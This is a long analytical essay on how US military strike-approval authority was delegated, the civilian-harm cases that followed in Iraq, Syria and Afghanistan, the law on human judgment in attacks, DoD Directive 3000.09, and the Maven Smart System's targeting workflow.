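The target is a workshop where an armed group builds car bombs. A block of flats stands next to it, with two floors of 60 by 40 feet, or 4,800 square feet in total. The planned bomb will explode inside the workshop. Half of the block's floor area lies within the radius, all in the outer half, so the affected area is 2,400 square feet and the casualty factor is 0.25. The regional table gives eight people per 1,000 square feet at night. The forecast is therefore 2.4 × 8 × 0.25 = 4.8 casualties, which the analyst rounds up to five, and the colonel may approve the strike.

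An hour later, a local ally reports that families fleeing the fighting have moved into the block. The analyst doubles the density to 16 people per 1,000 square feet, and the forecast rises to 9.6, which rounds to ten. The decision now belongs to the general, although the workshop, the bomb and the enemy are unchanged.

The colonel's staff can also bring the decision back to the colonel. If half the residents go out during the day, the daytime forecast is again 4.8, and the colonel may approve the strike if it takes place in daylight. The threshold does some good here because it gives the staff a reason to choose an hour when fewer people are home. But it also gives them a reason to doubt the ally's report or avoid asking who has moved in, since a commander who wants to keep a decision benefits from a low estimate, and the commander's own staff produces that estimate.

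### Authority moves down the ranks

The Obama administration reserved some strike decisions for senior levels. Presidential guidance issued in 2013 required central approval for drone strikes outside the main war zones. During the first year of the air campaign against the Islamic State group (ISIS), which began in Iraq in August 2014, any strike that might cause significant civilian casualties needed four-star approval at US Central Command, headquartered in Florida.

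Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gradualism to a Fault* (2021), by the air power historian Benjamin Lambeth, describes how strike approval authority then moved down the ranks. In September 2015, Central Command delegated more of this authority to Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who led the campaign from Kuwait. He passed it to the one-star generals who oversaw strike cells in Baghdad and Erbil. About a year later, his successor, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, gave targeting authority to colonels in those cells. Lambeth argues that there were not enough approving officers to cover every hour of the day until then.

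USA Today revealed part of this in April 2016. By then, MacFarland could order strikes expected to kill up to ten civilians without asking Central Command (Common Dreams, 2016). Colonel Steve Warren, the coalition's American spokesman in Baghdad, explained in Military Times' *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016) that the approving level depended on how many civilians the staff thought were at risk. MacFarland decided some cases and lower-ranking officers decided others, while the most dangerous strikes might still go to Central Command in Florida.

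Warren also described delegation by type of target. Once a higher headquarters had repeatedly seen requests to strike the same kind of target, such as oil trucks, it might tell the lower command to stop asking for approval. This relies on the superior's confidence that the next oil truck will resemble the earlier ones. It is a reasonable way to save time, provided someone checks afterwards whether the earlier strikes hit what the staff thought they had hit.

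Townsend also issued a directive on 26 December 2016 that sped up fire support for Iraqi troops. Lieutenant Colonel James Browning, who commanded an American infantry battalion working with them, welcomed the flexibility, according to The Washington Times (2017). In The Daily Signal's *In Shift From Obama, Trump Leans on Military in Fight Against Terrorism*, Townsend acknowledged that he wanted to "decentralize" decisions, while Pentagon officials stressed that the rules on risk to civilians had not changed. A government can let a more junior officer decide without changing the tolerated level of harm, but that officer may read the same rule differently.

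President Trump extended the shift beyond Iraq and Syria. PBS reported that by March 2017 he had given the military more authority for offensive air strikes on al-Qaeda-linked militants in Somalia and was considering wider powers in Yemen. His administration loosened the rules for both countries that year. Under Obama, commanders had complained that they had to seek approval for routine tactical decisions. In December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the American base in Somalia received early image-recognition software from the Maven programme. In Afghanistan, too, authority over strikes often moved further down the chain of command as the administration pressed the Taliban to accept a deal.

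### Talon Anvil and the self-defence exception

As far as public reporting shows, strike authority reached its lowest rank in a secret cell called Talon Anvil. About twenty people ran it from 2014 to 2019, working in three shifts a day from offices in Syria and Iraq. They picked targets using drone video and reports from Kurdish and other Syrian allies. The most senior enlisted member of the Army's Delta Force on duty, often a sergeant first class, had the power to order a strike, according to *NYT*, The Week's summary of the New York Times investigation that revealed the cell in 2021. A threshold in a general's orders is a weak limit if the same sergeant judges the target and approves the strike.

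Former colleagues disagreed more about the cell's care than its skill. In The New Arab's *Secret US military unit 'killed civilians' in anti-IS operations in Syria, Iraq*, a former Air Force intelligence officer said its members were "ruthlessly efficient and good at their jobs" but "also made a lot of bad strikes". People who worked with the cell said it sidestepped safeguards. Common Dreams' *Stomach-Wrenching Report Reveals Secret US Strike Command's High Civilian Death Toll* (2021) relays accounts of pilots who refused some of the cell's requests, CIA officers who complained, and drone cameras that operators turned away from targets. These accounts come from former insiders, many unnamed, but the pilots' refusals at least show that the aircrew's right to withhold a weapon could work as a check.

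Self-defence, which can include defending authorised allies, was one way to strike without the usual approvals. Under the 2015 instruction, damage estimates do not limit the right to self-defence. An officer who classes a strike as defensive need not refer the decision to a superior because of the number of civilians nearby. The officer must still limit the force to what the threat requires, but makes that judgement alone and usually in a hurry.

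A 2019 strike in Syria shows how much can depend on whether a strike is labelled self-defence. American-backed Syrian fighters said they were under fire and might be overrun, and asked for air support. An officer of the Army's 5th Special Forces Group looked at drone video, reportedly saw no civilians, and ordered the strike. According to SOFREP, a military news site, an F-15E then dropped 500-pound and 2,000-pound bombs, and the official log recorded a self-defence strike. The New York Times reported that dozens of civilians died and that video evidence contradicted the military's version.

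Accounts differ on who ordered the strike. Azmat Khan's December 2021 Times article, included in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* entry for the newspaper, attributes the order to Talon Anvil, a Delta Force cell, while SOFREP names an officer from a different unit. Both accounts may describe the same joint task force. The discrepancy matters because an inquiry into a bad strike has to begin by identifying the person who had authority to order it.

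### Kunduz, Mosul and Kabul

In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz. American staffs keep databases of medical sites so that planners can avoid them, but these protect a hospital only if the people firing recognize it as a listed site. The formal estimate might not have helped either. The instruction that the Joint Chiefs issued two months later did not require one for guns of up to 105 mm fired from aircraft, which include a gunship's main weapons. The Joint Chiefs reasoned that the danger from such guns depends mostly on where the rounds fall and little on the blast.

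On 13 January 2017, eighteen days after Townsend's directive, a drone crew and a ground controller watched a building in East Mosul and exchanged short typed messages between Erbil and Qatar. The crew reported a man with a rifle on a roof, then a man running in and out of the building, and the staff judged that ISIS was using it. The controller cleared the attack. After several strikes had brought the building down, someone typed "looks like children as well". Khan later found a survivor, Qusay Saad. ISIS had forced his family and two others into the building, an abandoned school. Unlike the families in the invented block of flats, the Saads had no one to report their arrival, and they were at breakfast when the first weapon hit.

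A few weeks later, an American aircraft hit a dark car at a junction in West Mosul because the staff believed it was a car bomb. Majid Mahmoud Ahmed was inside with his wife and two children, trying to escape the fighting. All four died, along with three other civilians. On 29 August 2021 American forces made a similar mistake in Kabul, where a drone strike killed ten members of one Afghan family. Officials wrongly announced that the vehicle it destroyed had been loaded with bombs.

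In these two cases, the error came before any estimate of civilian harm. A commander who believes a car carries a bomb will weigh the expected harm to bystanders against the lives the bomb might take. If the car instead carries a family, the commander can follow this method correctly and still reach a disastrous answer, because there is no bomb and the estimate of civilian harm leaves out the family.

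Approval thresholds in general have this weakness. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. Yet thresholds refer a strike to a senior officer based on how many civilians the staff expect it to harm. If the staff have not noticed any civilians, the estimate is low and the strike stays with the most junior person who can approve it.

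A higher approver might still catch some of these mistakes. A request to another headquarters takes time, and a drone can keep watching while the staff wait. New people may also ask a question that the first team has stopped asking. But in a strike cell, both officers may be watching the same video feed, and the senior one may repeat the error, as the superior of the USS Vincennes's captain did.

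### Speed, local knowledge and a missing comparison

Commanders' main argument for delegation was speed. Some targets are exposed only briefly, such as a high-ranking militant driving along an open road, an example given by Military Times. Warren expected faster strikes because requests no longer had to go to Florida. "This does not translate to more civilian casualties," he said of the change. Officers in Baghdad or Erbil could also speak directly to Iraqi units and often knew the ground better than staff on another continent.

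Lambeth goes further and argues that cautious leaders in Washington prolonged the war by at least two years. He cites an analyst who called the early rules the most restrictive of any air campaign by an American-led coalition. The number of weapons used rose from fewer than 200 a month in August 2014 to more than 3,000 in November 2015, two months after MacFarland received his new authority. But in the same period the administration was widening the list of permitted targets to include oil trucks and ISIS cash stores, and the most senior airman in the campaign was moving aircraft from patrols over friendly troops to attacks deeper in ISIS territory. Any of these changes could have increased the bombing. The figures also mostly predate the colonels' authority, so they are not evidence for that last step. Lambeth's claim of two lost years concerns the whole strategy, so it gives little help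 in deciding how senior an approving officer should be.

Critics answered that faster decisions can be worse, and that their consequences extend beyond the officer who makes them. After a 2017 strike in Mosul killed civilians, Andrew Exum, a former Pentagon official, told The Daily Signal: "You can delegate authority, but you can't delegate risk." He argued that the damage quickly becomes a political problem for the United States. The New Arab reported that Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and the State Department, found civilian casualties ten times higher in Syria than in similar operations in Afghanistan.

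Lewis's figure is alarming, but it does not show that delegation caused the difference. The wars also differed in urban density, the pace of the fighting, the quality of the allies' information and the enemy's use of civilians as cover. Even within Iraq, colonels gained their authority around the time the battle for Mosul began, and a campaign in a crowded city would probably have killed more civilians under any chain of approval.

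The best public evidence comes from 1,311 Pentagon assessments of alleged civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018, which the New York Times obtained through records requests and lawsuits. The military judged 216 of the allegations credible. In more than half of those, one or two civilians had entered the target area after the weapon was fired, a risk that the approving officer's rank can hardly affect. The Times reporter Azmat Khan thought that wider camera views or additional drones might have prevented many of these deaths. She also found that strikes planned well in advance often killed civilians, so haste does not explain all the deaths. In Ramadi in 2015, American forces bombed a building after watching a man drag an "unknown heavy object", which a military review later concluded was a child, into a fighting position.

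In other cases, the approving officer's choice did affect the outcome. In Mosul in 2016, a bomb aimed at one car hit three cars and killed three civilians, partly because the official who approved the strike had decided to save more precise weapons for later attacks. A general might have asked for the more precise weapon, or might have made the same choice for the same reason. Testing whether rank makes a difference would require comparing strikes with similar targets, surroundings and estimates that were approved by officers of different ranks. Khan looked for patterns in intelligence, decisions and execution, which is useful for finding causes but cannot isolate the effect of rank.

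The military's own reviews were poorly suited to provide that comparison. The command that approved a strike often reviewed it too. Officials interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two of the cases Khan obtained, and recommended full investigations in fewer than 12 per cent of the credible ones. They often dismissed a report because video showed no bodies in the rubble, even if the recording was too short to be conclusive. Lewis took part in a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs that might have drawn wider lessons, but the final report left out his analysis.

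This is a problem for the kind of delegation Warren described, in which a headquarters lets subordinates approve strikes on a type of target after seeing it many times. In July 2016 American special operations forces bombed what they took for three ISIS staging areas near Tokhar, in northern Syria, and reported 85 fighters killed. Khan found that they had hit houses where families were sheltering for the night, and that more than 120 villagers had died. A superior who read only the forces' own report would have had good reason to trust the same people with the next strike.

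## Law and policy on human judgment, 2012 to 2023

A government can raise or lower the rank required to approve an attack, because it sets that rule itself. It has less freedom under the law of war, which places duties directly on the people who arrange an attack. The fullest treaty statement of those duties is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if the expected harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

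The United States has signed the Protocol but not ratified it. However, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, most treaty obligations to respect the law of war, and to see that others respect it, have become customary law, which also binds states that are not party to the treaty.

### How far down the ranks Article 57 reaches

Article 57 does not mention rank. *The reservations to the Protocols additional to the Geneva Conventions* (Gaudreau, 2003) records that the delegates who negotiated the article were sharply divided over what it would demand of commanders. Violating the article can be a grave breach, for which a court may try an individual, so some delegates wanted wording precise enough for officers to know when they were committing a crime.

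Switzerland feared that the treaty would burden junior officers with responsibilities that normally fell to senior ones, and it was the only state to turn this worry into a limit by rank. When it ratified the Protocol in 1982, it entered a reservation, which let it accept the treaty only in part. The reservation limited the duties in Article 57(2) to "battalion or group commanders and higher echelons". A battalion commander is usually a lieutenant colonel. A Swiss captain who ordered his company's mortars to shell a farmhouse would have had no duty under that paragraph to check who was inside. Switzerland withdrew its reservations in June 2005.

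The Swiss lawyer Maurice Aubert thought the limit fully justified. It has some merit, because a lieutenant under fire has no lawyer or targeting staff and may not be able to see what is behind a wall. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in a commentary on the Protocol that Gaudreau quotes, reports that a very large majority of delegations wanted one rule for every situation, including close combat, where junior officers may have to decide the fate of civilians. The ICRC concludes that the high command must train these officers to decide correctly.

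The majority's position seems stronger, because the lieutenant already has to do only what is "feasible." Most of the ten states that defined the word took it to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, counting both military and humanitarian considerations. A lieutenant in a ditch can feasibly do much less than a staff with three days and a satellite. A limit by rank would also have missed some of the people who decide most, such as the sergeants first class who could order air strikes for the Talon Anvil cell in Syria, though they ranked far below a battalion commander.

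Thirteen states made declarations about what a decision-maker ought to have known. Most say roughly that commanders must decide on the information they have at the time, so a court should not judge them with hindsight. The wording differs in ways that could matter for software. In the declarations published in the treaty collection of WIPO, a UN agency, Austria treats the information "actually available" to the commander as decisive. Belgium also counts information the commander could feasibly have obtained. Suppose a recommendation appears on a colonel's screen with a link to the drone footage behind it, and she approves the strike without opening the link. Under the Belgian wording, if she had time to watch the footage, she is answerable for what it would have shown her. The Austrian wording probably leads to the same result, though her lawyer would have a stronger argument against it.

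It is also unclear who "plans" an attack when software does part of the work. A targeting officer who matches a bomb to a building plainly does. An engineer who sets the score at which a program marks a building as suspicious may influence thousands of attacks without planning any of them, and Article 57 is hard to apply to that person. It applies readily to the officer who accepts the program's proposal, however little thought he gives it. If he approves forty strikes in an hour, he has decided upon forty attacks and has a duty of verification in each.

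### Command responsibility and the duty to refuse

A superior can be guilty of a crime without ordering it. According to an ICRC legal factsheet, command responsibility requires that the superior had authority over the subordinate who committed the crime, knew or should have known of it, and failed to prevent or punish it. This liability is narrower than the administrative rule that a commander answers for everything the command does or fails to do. An army may dismiss a general because his unit performed badly, but a court must find all three elements to convict him on this basis.

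The treaties word the "should have known" standard differently. Under Article 86 of the Protocol, the test is whether superiors had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a breach was happening or about to happen. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, the test is whether a military commander should have known in the circumstances. On its face, the Rome wording can cover a commander who received no reports because he arranged not to get any, while the Protocol's wording depends on information he already had. Another ICRC paper treats these formulas as essentially one idea, constructive knowledge, meaning knowledge that the law attributes to someone who ought to have had it. A general who receives complaints that a strike cell is turning its cameras away from targets has been put on notice under either formula.

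These duties apply widely within an organisation. A text in the ICRC's online casebook treats everyone from strategic leaders to non-commissioned members with only a few subordinates as a commander. The ICRC commentary, as Case Matrix Network quotes it, extends Article 86 beyond a subordinate's direct superior to a hierarchy that includes the concept of control. A court will therefore look at whether an officer could in fact have stopped the crime, as well as at his formal position.

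Command responsibility has a gap for mistakes that begin with software. It depends on a subordinate's crime, and war crimes in the conduct of attacks generally require intent or knowledge. If a program labels a school as a barracks and everyone honestly believes it, there may be no crime for which a superior could be responsible. The Cove's 2026 article on the Australian commander with ninety seconds to decide relies on command responsibility to explain his duties. Article 57 seems a better fit because the commander makes the decision himself, and the model that recommended the target is not a subordinate he can discipline.

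Subordinates have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders. Under the Rome Statute, a soldier who commits a war crime on orders escapes liability only if he had a legal duty to obey the order, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. American military law applies a similar test, under which obedience is no defence if the soldier knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known.

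The threshold is high because an army could hardly function if soldiers refused every order they doubted. An order to shoot prisoners who have surrendered meets it, but an order to bomb a set of coordinates almost never does, because the person releasing the bomb cannot tell from the coordinates what is there. This safeguard is therefore strongest where the person at the weapon can see the victims, and it does little against a misidentification made at a distant headquarters.

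### Directive 3000.09

On 21 November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), it was the first policy on fully autonomous weapons announced by any country. The directive came out two days after Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban on such weapons. A revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it on 25 January 2023.

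Both editions classify a weapon by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system selects its own targets once someone has activated it, and it still counts as autonomous if a person is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Under the 2023 glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. A missile sent to destroy one of the four tanks on a certain road is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to find and destroy any T-72 in a valley is autonomous.

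In both texts, the central requirement is that designers build these systems so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, went through the new edition line by line in *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He calls the phrase a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations and writes that changing it would have been very significant.

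The directive does not define "appropriate". This lets it cover both a torpedo defence that must react in seconds and a bomber mission that takes a week to plan, where a single fixed standard would suit one of them badly, but it also lets an official call almost any arrangement appropriate. The duty also concerns design, so a screen that displays all the evidence for a strike allows its user to exercise judgment even if the user never reads the evidence. Other provisions partly make up for this. The services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise such judgment, and anyone who authorises or operates a weapon must do so with appropriate care and under the law of war.

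The directive also does not specify the rank of the person who judges. The 2023 text defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, which covers access to the controls but not authority to use them. The 2012 text came closer to addressing authority. It required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they could attack only targets that an "authorized human operator" had already selected. The 2023 text omits that sentence.

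Some officers have read the policy as stricter than it is. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said it required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". The directive permits autonomous weapons, though most of the lethal ones need approval from senior officials first.

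This senior review takes place twice, before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. Among other things, the reviewers check that the design allows appropriate levels of human judgment, that the weapon will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the time its commander intends, and that lawyers have examined the weapon. They approve a type of weapon and play no part in choosing its targets.

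| | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Senior reviewers | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the under secretary for research (before development) or acquisition (before fielding) |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
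| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that the weapon works as expected | To give "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Meaning of "target selection" | The determination that a target is to be engaged | The identification of a target for engagement |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from review | Those protecting manned bases and platforms, if they do not select people as targets | Also networked defences and those protecting uncrewed vehicles, if they attack only materiel |
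| Systems that are not weapons | No mention | Expressly excluded |

Scharre regards "sufficient confidence" as a weaker requirement than "ensure". He gives more weight to a new rule requiring another review when an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or intended targets change substantially. He also welcomes a requirement that acquisition officials record why a weapon needs no review, which makes it harder for a weapon to bypass a required review.

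The exemption for supervised defences covers the kind of automatic fire that the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot were built to provide. "Materiel" means equipment, not people, and Scharre lists aircraft as an example. By that standard, the British Tornado that a Patriot battery destroyed in 2003 was a materiel target, although two men were inside it.

The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 directive, a waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 version of this paragraph omits that exception, but another provision still requires the services to carry out legal reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and to make the reviews transparent. It also pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

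### Why software that recommends targets can fall outside

The 2023 edition of the directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", so a program that reads satellite images and produces a ranked list of targets is exempt if officials regard it as an information tool. The rules that the Maven Smart System's developers must follow therefore depend on whether it counts as a weapon.

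If officials do treat the program as part of a weapon system, that system is probably semi-autonomous. Under both editions, such a system may automate functions such as acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators, prioritising selected targets and timing when to fire. An operator must keep control over the decision to select each target. The system must still meet the requirements on testing, legal review and human judgment, but it needs senior review only if it also has an autonomous mode.

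Two hypothetical officers attack the same forty vehicles. One releases a swarm of drones that find and strike any armoured vehicle inside a ten-kilometre square. The other has a program mark the forty vehicles in that square, accepts them all in four minutes, and hits them with guided rockets. Under the directive, the drones need approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials before development and again before fielding. The program and the rockets need neither approval, although the second officer spent an average of six seconds on each vehicle and may know no more about them than the first. The directive's distinction makes sense if an operator's selection is a real decision, but its definitions include no test of whether it is.

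The new definition of target selection makes this line a little harder to draw. In 2012 the department defined selection as a determination that a target should be engaged, which sounds like an officer's decision. Its 2023 definition is an identification for engagement, which arguably describes what a program does when it draws up a ranked strike list. The department would presumably answer that the program identifies only potential targets until somebody accepts them.

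Article 36 of the Protocol also requires states to examine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful to use. The Cove describes an ongoing academic dispute over how this applies to decision-support systems, in particular whether a state must repeat the review when a developer retrains or replaces the underlying model. A supplier can change a recommendation program's behaviour with an update, whereas a rocket stays much the same for twenty years after its review. Whatever the outcome of the dispute, Article 57 still binds the person who uses the program, because it applies to attacks however people plan them.

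### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 takes its name from that article. From 2013 it argued that international law should require meaningful human control over each individual attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with putting human control at the centre of the debate on autonomous weapons. One of its early papers was a memorandum to delegates at a November 2013 meeting in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists the memorandum in its bibliography. States began discussing autonomous weapons under the convention the following year.

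The group used the word "meaningful" to exclude empty approvals. In its view, a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer's indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. This standard is stricter than the American directive's because it concerns the approver's state of mind as well as what the system's design allows.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly, partly because governments could endorse it without agreeing on what it meant. Critics doubted that it added anything. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point found that the first element advocates proposed, a duty to gather enough information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects, already exists in the law of war. The point is fair, but a duty on the attacker does not oblige a manufacturer to build a system that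 supplies the information in time. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* treats control as a requirement for design and development, because the operator can influence only what the designers have left open.

States have not agreed on wording. The Cove reports that forty-two of them issued a joint statement in favour of meaningful human control in September 2025, and that Australia did not join. The United States has kept the phrase appropriate levels of human judgment. British policy of 2024 refers to appropriate human oversight, and NATO's principles refer to appropriate levels of judgment and care. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the UN's group of government experts has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines elements of both positions. None of these phrases specifies which post should hold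 the control.

### Ekelhof's objection

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof thought the debate had started from a false picture of ordinary war. People who wanted to keep meaningful human control assumed that pilots and gunners already had it. In *Autonomous weapons*, Ekelhof (2018) tested that assumption by examining a routine mission, drawing on interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners.

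An F-16 pilot receives an order to bomb a military compound at night, under cloud and in heavy rain. Her briefing package describes the target and gives its coordinates, a damage estimate, the recommended weapons and the aim points. She or her crew loads the coordinates into the aircraft. When the target is within range, the aircraft's computer suggests the best moment to release the bomb, and she presses the release. The bomb steers itself by satellite signals. She never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and does no legal analysis. Because the risk to civilians is low, she may not need to ask for approval in flight. She has to trust the officers who validated the target and the machines that guide the bomb.

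In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, written for a policy journal, Ekelhof (2019) argues that control over weapons is "distributed" across the military organisation. Intelligence staff, lawyers, planners and commanders have already made the important choices by the time a pilot presses a switch at a computer's suggestion, some of them before anyone had picked a weapon. The pilot knows roughly what the weapon will do to a target that others have described to her, and whether that makes her decision an informed one is open to argument. Ekelhof thinks it is more useful to ask whether the organisation as a whole can ensure control. She warns that a treaty based on a single moment of decision at the trigger could weaken existing law.

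Some early advocates of meaningful human control replied that they had always meant more than control over the trigger. In an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania, a contributor to the early papers recalls that those papers covered the systems, processes and doctrines that uphold control over time. On this account, Ekelhof's objection applies to a narrow version of the idea that was common in diplomacy, and the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

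A harder reply is that when control is spread across an organisation, nobody may actually exercise it. Ekelhof's pilot can reasonably trust the target file because somebody examined the compound earlier. But if a program had proposed the target, the analyst might pass it on because a targeting officer will check it, while the officer assumes that the analyst has looked at the images. The commander would then see an entry that two specialists have cleared. All three would have formally done their jobs, though nobody had asked whether the building is a barracks. Article 36's complaint about the fire button would then apply to everyone in the chain.

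Ekelhof's description of military practice is convincing and matches the warehouse strike described earlier, in which no single person knew everything. But her argument that distributed control can replace a decision at the trigger holds only if an identifiable person, with the time and power to say no, has answered each necessary question, such as what the building is and how many people live next door. Article 57 supports this condition, since it addresses "those" who plan or decide on an attack and does not excuse one of them because another was also involved.

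### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues, who work at Australian universities and RAND Australia, proposed in 2026 to replace the phrase "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They argue that control suits a person who closely manages machines with little autonomy. In their view, one person who directs many capable robots cannot manage them that closely, and trying to would lose the military advantage of having them, so the person's role shifts from control to command.

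The distinction between command and control comes from military doctrine. Australian doctrine gives command five elements. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, makes decisions, and leads. Control is the narrower authority over part of what other organisations do, and it concerns the execution of orders. The proposal would, with qualifications, extend mission command to machines, which would make local decisions within a person's stated intent. Hepworth and colleagues do not claim that machines can meet every condition of mission command. They find that machines can meet several of its principles in some cases but not others, depending on the machine's task and its role beside people.

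The proposal usefully includes authority and accountability in its definition, which "control" and "judgment" leave out. But mission command rests on mutual trust between people. A lieutenant who receives a vague order can ask what it means, and she can face a court if she commits a crime in carrying it out. Because a machine cannot be prosecuted, the commander's duty to punish cannot apply to it. The commander would answer for the machine's choices much as he answers for a subordinate's, yet he could command faultlessly, stating his intent clearly and setting sensible limits on risk, and still not know that the next target was a clinic. For strikes that could kill civilians, somebody would still have to carry out the verification that Article 57 requires, either before the machine set out or while it was choosing a target.

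## Maven Smart System: from marking images to sending fire orders, 2017 to 2025

Someone has to look at the evidence to verify a target, but by 2017 the American military was recording far more drone video than its analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence colonel at the Pentagon, wanted software to make a first pass through it. One of his colleagues paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. In a demonstration, the model put a white dot on the screen each time a particular object appeared. This persuaded Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, to approve Project Maven in April 2017. He wanted it in the field by the end of the year.

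### From drone video to a shared platform

The team met Work's deadline by sending its models to Somalia, where American special operations forces were fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group. The operators found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later had some success using it to detect people and vehicles. During one live raid it marked a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen, but more than half of its detections were wrong. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) reports, citing Manson's book, that the first models' accuracy was below 30 per cent in new terrain, and at times below 10 per cent. Such a tool can still help analysts decide where to look, but it will mislead them if they accept its marks without checking.

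Google supplied some of the early algorithms but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. At first, units displayed Maven's detections in whatever program they already used to watch drone video. From 2018, Cukor worked on a dedicated display with several organisations, including the data company Palantir and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Palantir's prototype largely won and became the Maven Smart System. "Maven" still refers to the wider Pentagon programme, including the image-recognition models. The Smart System is the platform where people see the models' output alongside other data and act on it.

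In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of ISIS, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Drawing on Manson's book, Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died. A third, Barakat, lost an arm and told NPR that they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim. The software seems to have been right that a vehicle was there, but it could not determine who was inside or why they were on that road, so the commander had to judge that during the raid.

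In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a force that deploys at short notice, began testing the platform for targeting. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to send the Ukrainians "points of interest", time-stamped packages with a possible target's elevation and slightly imprecise location. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day. The label was meant to avoid suggesting that Americans were fighting Russia. Ukrainian forces did the firing.

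Use then spread to every US military service, and NATO acquired its own version in spring 2025. By May 2025 the platform reportedly had more than 20,000 users. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, puts the number at roughly 80,000 in 2026, but extrapolates this from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months.

### The workflow, step by step

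Before the Smart System, staff moved target information by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Cukor said that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. The Smart System puts the whole sequence on one screen. The table combines descriptions from CSIS and *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system.

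| Step | What the software does | What a person does | What these accounts leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Puts drone and satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map; US Central Command had 179 sources in 2024 | Makes no decision about a target yet | How old each item is when it reaches the user |
| Detection | Marks possible targets, for example with a yellow box | Chooses which algorithms to run, and can switch them off | Who sets how confident a model must be before it marks something |
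| Validation | Shows the detection with related data | An analyst accepts or rejects the label | The analyst's rank and the time allowed |
| Nomination | Passes accepted detections to the people who choose targets | Staff keep the lawful targets and set priorities | Who makes the legal check, and whether the software requires one |
| Weapon pairing | Proposes and ranks available weapons | A user compares them and selects one | Where the collateral damage estimate comes in |
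| Approval | Sends the request through the chain of command | Somebody in that chain approves or refuses | Which post decides, and for which targets |
| Transmission | Passes the order to the firing unit | A user orders the strike | Whether the firing unit must confirm |
| Assessment | Shows sensor video of the result and stores reports | Analysts examine the damage | Who looks for civilian casualties |

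Validation is the first step at which a person must act, and it can take little effort. One officer told Manson how he agreed with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Each click met the requirement for human validation, whether or not he had examined the image.

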